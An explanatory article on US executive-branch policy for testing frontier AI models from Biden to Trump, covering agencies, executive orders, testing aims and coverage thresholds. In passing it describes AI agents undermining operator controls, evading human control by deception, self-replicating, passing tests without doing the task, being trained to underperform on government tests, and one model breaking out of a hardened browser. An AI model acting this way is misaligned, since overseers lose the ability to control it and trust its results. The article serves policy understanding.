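# US executive branch policy on safety testing of frontier AI models, from Biden to Trump

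## Background: who tests AI models for the US government, and how policy changed from 2023 to 2026

Safety testing of frontier AI models means examining the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, preferably before their public release. The US executive branch does this mostly by agreement with the companies that build the models. No federal law requires companies to submit a model for testing before release. Presidents and their agencies have made the policy through executive orders, contracts and public pledges, and much of it has changed with the presidency. Joe Biden signed a long order on AI on 30 October 2023. Donald Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 Trump signed his own order asking companies to give the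 government early access to their most powerful models.

### Frontier models and evaluations

An AI model is a program containing billions of numbers, which a company's computers adjust during training until the program is good at producing text, code or images. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a contract or explaining a disease. Once its developer connects it to other software, it can also carry out long tasks by itself, and people then call it an agent. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so models that qualified in 2023 no longer do.

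Few companies train frontier AI models. By 5 May 2026, five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had arrangements for government testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Before releasing a model, a developer normally adds safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filters that block dangerous answers, and monitoring of what users do.

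An evaluation is a structured test of a model. In many evaluations, testers write tasks with checkable results, such as finding a flaw in software, and count how many the model completes. Others test behaviour, such as whether an agent stays within the limits its operator set. Testers may also attack the safeguards by repeatedly rewording a harmful request to see whether the model eventually complies.

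Some dangers depend on what a person could do with a model's help, which an exam score does little to measure. To assess them, testers can compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". Federal guidance on measuring uplift is still in draft. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump told federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to use instead of "artificial intelligence".

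A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the model may lack the ability, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the testers may have given it poor tools. Developers therefore often give government testers versions with weakened or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. High scores can also mislead, since an agent sometimes finds a way to pass a test without doing the task.

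### Why a government might want to test before release

The danger of cyberattacks moved the Trump administration to act. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of a model called Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Attackers and defenders can both use this ability, so defenders benefit from having it first. If the people who run a hospital's or a utility's computers can use such a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair flaws that an attacker would otherwise find first, a head start that testing after release does not give them.

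An AI model could give a would-be attacker knowledge about biological or chemical weapons that they lack. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This is the company's own account of suspected misuse. It does not establish that anyone came close to a weapon, but it shows why a developer cannot treat the risk as purely hypothetical. Government scientists have an advantage in testing models for weapons expertise because much of the knowledge needed to write realistic tests is secret. The testing agreements of 2026 allow for work in classified settings.

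Loss of human control is a different kind of danger because it needs no malicious user. An agent might pursue a task in ways that its operator forbade, or get around the controls meant to stop it. In October 2026, three federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents take uninstructed actions that undermine an operator's controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the guidance covers incidents during training and evaluation. That scope shows a limit of pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model before its developer releases it. An agent can cause trouble inside the developer's own systems well before the government's test begins.

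Developers run their own evaluations and know their models better than any outsider. They also have products to sell and competitors to beat, and officials who rely on their results have no independent check on them. But outside review can delay a product, and Trump put off signing his order in May 2026 because he feared it would make American companies lose their lead over China. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models could attract attackers.

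### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to executive branch officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but everyone accepts that the power exists. An order has legal force only if the president can trace it to the Constitution or to a power that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*).

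The Supreme Court applied that rule against a president in 1952. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued and won. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had earlier rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion that courts still use to judge such cases. He argued that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Between the two he described a "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.

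A president can tell the Commerce Department to run an AI testing office, or an intelligence agency to write cyber tests, because these are the president's own agencies working under existing law. But a president needs a statute granting the power to compel a private company to hand over a model, or even a test result.

Sometimes an existing law gives the executive branch the power to compel companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize contracts that serve national defence, and to allocate materials, services and facilities for it. Trump invoked the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants open during the pandemic, and Biden used it in 2023 to require some AI developers to report test results. Export-control law can also compel companies, and it is relevant to the Trump administration's action against Anthropic in June 2026.

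Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains a similar limit. Its section on frontier models creates no authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This limit applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. An agency with a suitable statute can therefore still restrict a company, even though testing under the order is voluntary.

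Orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by George H. W. Bush that made federal contractors tell employees the law did not require them to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. A law would have been much harder to change. An order also cannot spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Trump's June order gives several agencies new work but relies on existing funds.

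Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies built under it. The federal testing office remained in place after Biden's order was revoked, as did its testing agreements with companies, after some renegotiation. These agreements are contracts under which a developer voluntarily gives the office access to its models. A public pledge is weaker still, since it is only a published promise by companies to the White House, with no penalty for breaking it.

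### The agencies involved

Three of the bodies belong to the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards but is not a regulator. Its role in AI goes back to Trump's first term. In the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump told NIST to lead a plan for federal work on technical standards for reliable and trustworthy AI. The White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020) set principles for agencies' own use of AI, including regular testing, but gave NIST no further task.

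An office within NIST tests commercial models and holds the agreements with developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI*. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. By October 2026 the office had become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though most of its agreements and published assessments use the name CAISI. It leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and has published a study of one from the Chinese company Z.ai.

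The third Commerce body, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers export controls, which restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and people. Companies must obey these controls, but they can decline to sign an agreement with CAISI.

Two security agencies gained importance in 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems. It is part of the Defense Department, which also uses the name Department of War. Under Trump's June order, the NSA's director decides which models have enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models", the category to which early government access applies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps critical infrastructure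 operators protect theirs.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science and led work on the AI Action Plan, the administration's general AI strategy, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director, also in the White House, coordinates cybersecurity policy across the government.

Several agencies therefore share authority over testing. Under the June order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the arrangements for early access. They must consult several other bodies, including NIST, which houses CAISI, the office that works most directly with developers on testing. The White House has also sought more control over CAISI. Lutnick invited the heads of the science and cyber offices to help manage it in the spring of 2026, and by October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials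 to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information.

### Timeline

The main events run from the first company pledges to a federal report due in early 2027. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the time limits behind the last two entries. A draft legal definition is due 60 days from 29 September. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose creation Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to produce its report.

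| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI companies make voluntary safety pledges to the Biden White House; a second round follows in September | Crowell & Moring |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI | Congressional Research Service |
| August 2024 | The testing office announces agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | MeriTalk |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Congressional Research Service |
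| 3 June 2025 | Lutnick announces that the US AI Safety Institute will become CAISI | MeriTalk |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | House Science Committee |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Axios |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI and security | White House |
| June 2026 | An export-control directive requires Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model | Congressional Research Service |
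| By early August 2026 | The White House completes its voluntary testing framework | CBS News |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
| 28 November 2026 | Deadline for draft legislative language defining "super intelligence" | Crowell & Moring |
| About 1 February 2027 | Deadline for the Super Intelligence Force's report on AI's risks and opportunities | Crowell & Moring |

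## What the testing is for: safety, national security and political neutrality

US officials have given four aims for testing AI models. They want to prevent accidents, including cases in which a model gets out of its operator's control. They want to prevent misuse by finding out whether a model would help someone break into computers or build a weapon. They also want to check models for political bias and learn how American models compare with Chinese ones.

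Each aim requires a different test. Testers check for misuse by making harmful requests, and for loss of control by watching how an agent behaves. They may check for political bias by asking a model matching questions about a left-wing and a right-wing politician and comparing the answers. They compare countries by running American and Chinese models through the same tasks.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Trump's July 2025 order on federal AI purchases, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), describes an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. That model failed on political neutrality, as Trump understood it, and on historical accuracy. It could still pass a test for cyber misuse, because a program that only draws pictures is little help to someone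 breaking into computers. Another model could answer every political question even-handedly and also write working attack software.

### Safety and civil rights under Biden

Biden opened Executive Order 14110, in October 2023, by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, eliminate jobs, weaken competition and threaten national security. He then set eight principles for federal policy, the first being that AI must be safe and secure. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) ties that principle to testing by calling for reliable, standardized evaluations and ways to reduce risks before systems are put to use. Under a separate principle, on equity and civil rights, Biden also called for technical evaluations because AI had deepened discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care.

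The definition of red-teaming in Biden's order combined several of these aims. In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and search a system for flaws. The order's examples of flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, and risks of misuse. The order also singled out a category of powerful model, which it called a dual-use foundation model. By its definition, such a model might automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

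Civil rights carried less weight in the order's specific instructions. Biden required some developers to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the reports had to cover biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself, but not discrimination.

A year later, in the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) assigned particular agencies to carry out these general aims. He made the AI Safety Institute, now known as CAISI, the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. He told the Commerce Department to lead unclassified tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", which concerns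 what a model can do without human direction. He put the Energy Department in charge of nuclear risks and gave the NSA 120 days to develop classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks.

Biden warned of both deliberate misuse and accidents, writing that AI systems without protections could cause harm "even without malicious intent". He also wanted the unclassified tests to address human rights, civil rights and civil liberties, including privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. But he added "as appropriate" to that instruction, which let officials decide how much of this testing to do, if any.

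The memorandum's deadlines for testing frontier models did not mention civil rights. The Energy Department had 180 days to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model's nuclear and radiological knowledge and capabilities. Within the same period, and if developers cooperated, the AI Safety Institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Biden listed four things for the institute to look for:

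- help with offensive cyber operations;
- faster development of biological or chemical weapons;
- malicious behaviour that a model carries out autonomously;
- the ability to automate the development of other models with such capabilities.

The institute could add risks of its own. The 180 days ran out in April 2025, three months after Biden left office.

Biden also warned that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors, and he told agencies to protect American AI companies from foreign spies. But his instructions on testing did not include a comparison between American and Chinese models. He treated testing as a way to help the country compete, because it would preserve American leadership and promote the adoption of reliable AI.

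### A new purpose in early 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order, along with others, on his first day back in office through Executive Order 14148 (section 2(ggg), according to a note in the U.S. Code). He gave his reasons later that month in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He described some existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and wrote that American AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", with the stated aims of promoting human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Executive Order 14179 uses the word "safe" only when it cites the title of Biden's order.

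Trump told three of his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose doing so, as the law allowed. The review also covered the 2024 memorandum, because Biden had issued it to carry out an instruction in the revoked order. Trump did not tell agencies to stop testing models, but his order left open which testing tasks would continue. It gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

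Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach in a speech to foreign leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, which had been the title of a similar conference a couple of years earlier. He argued that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He suspected that large companies were asking for safety regulation because it would protect them from smaller rivals.

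He was more concerned about bias and foreign adversaries. He mocked image generators that had shown George Washington as black, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. He also accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and said the administration would block such efforts. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join a statement on AI that more than 60 nations signed at the summit.

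But Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted Vance as acknowledging that his approach did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window". A speech also doesn't change any agency's duties, so the plan that the White House published five months later is better evidence of what the administration wanted its testers to do.

### Testing in the AI Action Plan

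The White House's *AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, includes a passage on evaluating national security risks in frontier models. The plan puts this passage under international matters, alongside export controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence.

The plan's reasoning explains this placement. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, is based on the belief that America leads in AI capability. If that is right, dangers testers find in an American model today are likely to appear soon in foreign adversaries' models. Testing American models therefore gives the government advance warning about foreign ones, as well as information about a product Americans may use.

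The White House told CAISI to lead these evaluations, working with developers and other agencies that had the right expertise. It named the risks of cyberattacks, "novel security vulnerabilities", and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Those assessments should cover the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI, and the state of international competition.

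Under the plan's section on free speech, CAISI was also to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish evaluations where appropriate. The White House did not give CAISI a matching task for American models. Under the plan, the government would instead address their political bias through purchasing, by contracting only with developers whose language models were objective.

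In the same part of the plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The edit showed that the White House no longer wanted federal guidance to treat those subjects as AI risks, but it did not ban anyone from testing a model for discrimination.

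The plan's passage on frontier evaluations does not mention autonomy, deception or self-replication, loss-of-control concerns that had all appeared in Biden's documents. Elsewhere in the plan, however, the White House admitted that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with help from CAISI. The programme would study how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attempts to trick them. The White House also proposed a hackathon in which outside researchers would test AI systems for weaknesses, including weaknesses in control. The main reason it gave for this work was that the military and other national security agencies cannot rely on a system whose behaviour they cannot predict.

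### Political neutrality in federal purchases

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, on what he called "woke AI". It requires agencies that buy large language models to choose only those built according to two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

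Biden and Trump both objected to biased AI but meant different things by bias. Biden was mainly concerned about systems that treated people unfairly because of characteristics such as race. Trump's order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of distortion. The two ideas overlap in places. One of Trump's examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for people of other races. A tester using Biden's definition of red-teaming could have recorded that refusal as a discriminatory output.

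The order covers only federal purchases. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. He also allowed vendors to meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgments, for example by sharing its evaluations or its system prompt, which is a company's standing instructions to the model.

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to obtain four things from anyone selling them a language model: its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies that want more can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations and an explanation of its methods, which might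 include testing pairs of prompts on political topics.

In this system, the company that sells the model also supplies most of the evidence that it is neutral. Hickok (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. Her criticism is fair as far as testing goes, because the minimum requirements neither include an independent test nor oblige the vendor to hand over bias scores. But if a vendor breaks the neutrality terms and does not fix the problem, an agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. CAISI's agreements, by contrast, are voluntary for the developer.

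Vought also kept these rules separate from the testing of dangerous capabilities. They are not binding for national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply them there where practicable. They also do not govern the government's work on general methods for testing AI, such as standards for red-teaming, so the neutrality order did not give CAISI the job of checking American models for political bias.

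### Did the aims change, or only the words?

The table compares the testing tasks in five documents. It leaves out Executive Order 14179, which set no tests.

| Document | Accidents and loss of control | Misuse | Bias | Comparison with foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Evasion of human control, self-replication | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Discriminatory outputs | None |
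| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Autonomous malicious behaviour, automated development of dangerous models | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Discrimination and civil rights, "as appropriate" | None |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research on control, and a hackathon | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive | Censorship and party talking points in Chinese models | Capabilities, adoption and state of competition |
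| Executive Order 14319, July 2025 | None | None | Truthfulness and neutrality of models that agencies buy | None |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026, section on frontier models | None | Cyber | None | None |

The column on misuse is the best evidence that mainly the vocabulary changed. Biden wrote of "safety, security, and trustworthiness" and the Trump White House of "national security risks", but both wanted to know whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage on frontier evaluations the day the plan appeared, especially its recognition of new national security risks.

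The arrangements for testing also stayed much the same. Biden made the AI Safety Institute the "primary" point of contact for developers in 2024, and NIST used almost the same phrase in May 2026 for CAISI, the institute's new name. Developers cooperated voluntarily under both presidents. Biden had already asked the NSA for classified cyber tests before Trump gave it a larger role in 2026. The institute's change of name fits this reading too, because the office kept testing models.

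Others saw a change of substance. The National Law Review's *Winning the Race* (2025) called the Action Plan a significant shift from an approach that had emphasized civil rights, equity and reducing risk to one that prioritized deregulation, infrastructure and global competitiveness. If that is right, the government now looks for fewer kinds of harm, and a model could pass its tests while treating some groups worse than others.

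On civil rights, the documents support this second reading. Biden told the government's testers to consider discrimination where appropriate, and the plan has no equivalent for American models. The practical loss may be smaller than the change on paper, because Biden left discrimination out of his interim reporting list and his deadlines for early tests. Officials could have followed his instructions and still tested little for it.

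Loss of control is a more serious gap. Biden required the institute to look for autonomous behaviour in its first tests. In 2025 the White House moved the subject into research, but general research on controlling AI does not show whether a particular new model is safe to release. The plan introduces its list of national security risks with "such as", so CAISI could still test for autonomy, but the plan did not require it to.

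Testing policy gave increasing weight to China. Biden mentioned strategic competitors as a reason to lead in AI, whereas the Action Plan called for the government's testers to study foreign models. By May 2026, NIST said that one purpose of its agreements with American developers was a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". Test results now also help officials judge how far ahead American companies are, which is useful but does not make any model safer.

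The testing aims in force in 2026 cover some risks more fully than others. In his June order, Trump told agencies to build a classified process that measures only advanced cyber capability, according to the text published by the White House. A model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for early government access under that order, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. Preventing loss of control became an aim again in September, when six companies signed a public pledge called the Accord at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies promised to track models' "alignment", meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. The companies and their outside auditors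 are to do that checking, rather than government testers.

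## Which models are covered: computing power or measured capability

Officials who want to test frontier models first need a rule for which models count. Biden's 2023 order relied on the amount of computation used to train a model, while Trump's June 2026 order relies on how well a model performs in a secret test of hacking ability. A developer can estimate the computation before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

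### Biden's definition and thresholds

To count as a dual-use foundation model under the 2023 order, a model had to meet five conditions, according to the text in the Federal Register:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally used self-supervision, which means learning from raw material (by predicting the next word of a text, for example) without answers labelled by people;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
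- it was useful in a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well at tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

A model's safeguards did not affect whether it met the definition. A model capable of helping with a cyberattack was covered even if it refused to help. This rule was sensible because users sometimes get around safeguards.

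The last condition is hard to apply because finding out whether a model is good at something dangerous takes testing. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and he supplied numbers to use in the meantime. Developers had to report to the government on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

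These thresholds did not exactly match the definition of a dual-use foundation model. They applied to "any model" above them, regardless of its number of parameters, so a small biology model could trigger the reporting duty without meeting the definition. A dangerous model that took little computation to train could meet the definition but fall below the thresholds.

Biden also set a threshold for computing clusters, the groups of linked machines on which developers train models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because machines don't work at their theoretical maximum.

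### Estimating a model's training computation

The standard estimate for a language model is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two take place when the model processes the token, and about four when the training software works out how to adjust the model.

For a model with 400 billion parameters, the threshold falls here:

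6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × tokens = 10²⁶

tokens = 10²⁶ ÷ (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.2 × 10¹³

The model reaches the threshold at about 42 trillion tokens. If its developer stopped at 15 trillion, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the threshold. A biology model with 10 billion parameters would reach its lower threshold at about 1.7 trillion tokens. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only the parameters in use.

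The estimate leaves out the computation a model uses after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, and an agent can attempt the same task many times. Both can improve results without adding to the training total, so a model below the threshold might outperform one above it if it has more time to work.

The formula also leaves out much of the later training. After the main run, developers often have a model make a great many attempts at tasks and reward the successful ones. Biden's threshold applied to the computing power used to train a model, wording broad enough to include this later work. A developer who relied on the formula alone could therefore underestimate the total.

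A fixed computing threshold also exempts increasingly capable models over time, because developers can produce the same ability with less computation as training methods and data improve. Officials could have dealt with this by updating the threshold regularly, but they would have had to keep estimating how much computation a dangerous ability required.

### Trump's classified benchmark

The Congressional Research Service noted in July 2026 that Trump's order does not define "covered frontier model". The order directs agencies to build a classified benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing models) and decide what level of cyber capability qualifies. The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, according to the White House text. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

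OpenAI's rules give a public example of such a threshold. The company rates a model's cyber capability as "critical" if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Al Bayan's *ألتمان* reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer running it. The NSA's threshold could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

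Christopher Koopman, head of the technology think tank the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot refuse the label even if they decline to hand over a model. He told Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides by a benchmark "you can't see or contest". He is right that developers cannot refuse the label for models already on sale, because the NSA can test those like any other customer. Before release, the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation to test a model.

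According to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised Trump on AI, said those involved in the discussions had agreed that the order would apply only to models representing "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example and said the order would not apply to "incremental version numbers of existing models". Neither phrase is in the order, so his account is evidence of what some of the order's supporters intended, but it does not bind the NSA.

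The administration described its voluntary testing framework to companies on 4 August 2026 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Both *Scoop* and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

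"National security risks" could include biological weapons, although the order's benchmark measures only cyber capability. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) described a narrower test, based on state-of-the-art cybersecurity and attack capabilities. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that developers and the White House might disagree about what counts as state-of-the-art. People familiar with the plan expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify.

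The definition was no clearer a month later. In September, a source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered as one of the framework's unanswered questions.

### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the parameters set during training. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. Closed models stay on computers the developer controls, and customers pay for access.

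Biden's definition made no exception for open-weight models. He said publishing weights could greatly benefit innovation but warned that it could let users remove a model's safeguards. He gave the commerce secretary 270 days to seek views on the risks and benefits.

Trump's order does not mention open weights either. The exemption comes from the unpublished framework. Axios' original report confirms that the framework excludes open models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. The exemption may not last, since officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

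The administration wants other countries to adopt American open models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that on the day of the briefing, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called open source a "vital" part of American AI because start-ups may lack access to the most advanced systems. In late November a White House official again expressed "strong support" for open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that sufficiently capable open models could help people turn public information into biological weapons. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute, as does the chipmaker Nvidia on the other side.

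The exemption is hard to justify as a safety measure. A developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after discovering a problem, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of equal ability. The exemption would also be unnecessary if, as its defenders usually argue, open models lag behind the best closed ones, because few would then reach a high cyber threshold on the benchmark.

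### Comparing the two rules

Biden's rule was much easier for developers to predict, because they could calculate a training run's computing power while planning it. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts Trump's classified and presumably changing benchmark with the public criteria in the European Union's AI Act. Trump's order lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. Still, Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

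Cairncross defended a flexible approach, saying a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it completed the process, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. That is a good reason to revise a threshold often, but not to keep the general definition secret. Neil Chilson, the Abundance Institute's head of AI policy, drew a distinction similar to Mitchell's, saying there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

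Developers could try to game either rule. Under Biden's rule, a company could stop training just short of 10²⁶ operations and improve the model by giving it more time to reason. Hiding a large training run would have been harder, because owners of big computing clusters had to report those clusters too. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in the same Axios article that companies might "game" capability benchmarks. A developer could train a model to do badly on tasks it expected the government to use. Keeping the tasks secret makes this harder, because developers cannot easily prepare a model for tasks they have not seen. But a company could also leave the framework by publishing the model's weights, if it were willing to give up exclusive control of the model.

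The benchmark measures hacking ability directly, so it is more relevant to cyber risk than training computation, which is only a rough sign of general ability. A model may exceed 10²⁶ operations without being dangerous. But the computing threshold was not tied to a particular danger, so it also covered large models that a cyber benchmark would miss. The lower threshold of 10²³ operations also covered small models in the field of greatest biological concern.

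The term "state-of-the-art" creates another gap because it compares a model with its rivals, while the harm a model can do depends on its own capabilities, such as whether it can attack a hospital's computers. A model that qualified in August could fall behind the state of the art by December and still be just as able to attack an unpatched system.

### Four hard cases

The table applies the 2023 computing threshold and the reported 2026 rules to models that are difficult to classify.

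| Model | 2023 threshold | 2026 order and framework |
|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a large one | Usually outside | Inside if closed and capable enough |
| Open-weight Chinese model | Mostly out of reach | Outside |
| Modest upgrade of a covered model | Inside if total training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Disputed |
| Model used only inside the company | Inside if training exceeds 10²⁶ operations | Developer can ask for a decision, but early access depends on a planned release |

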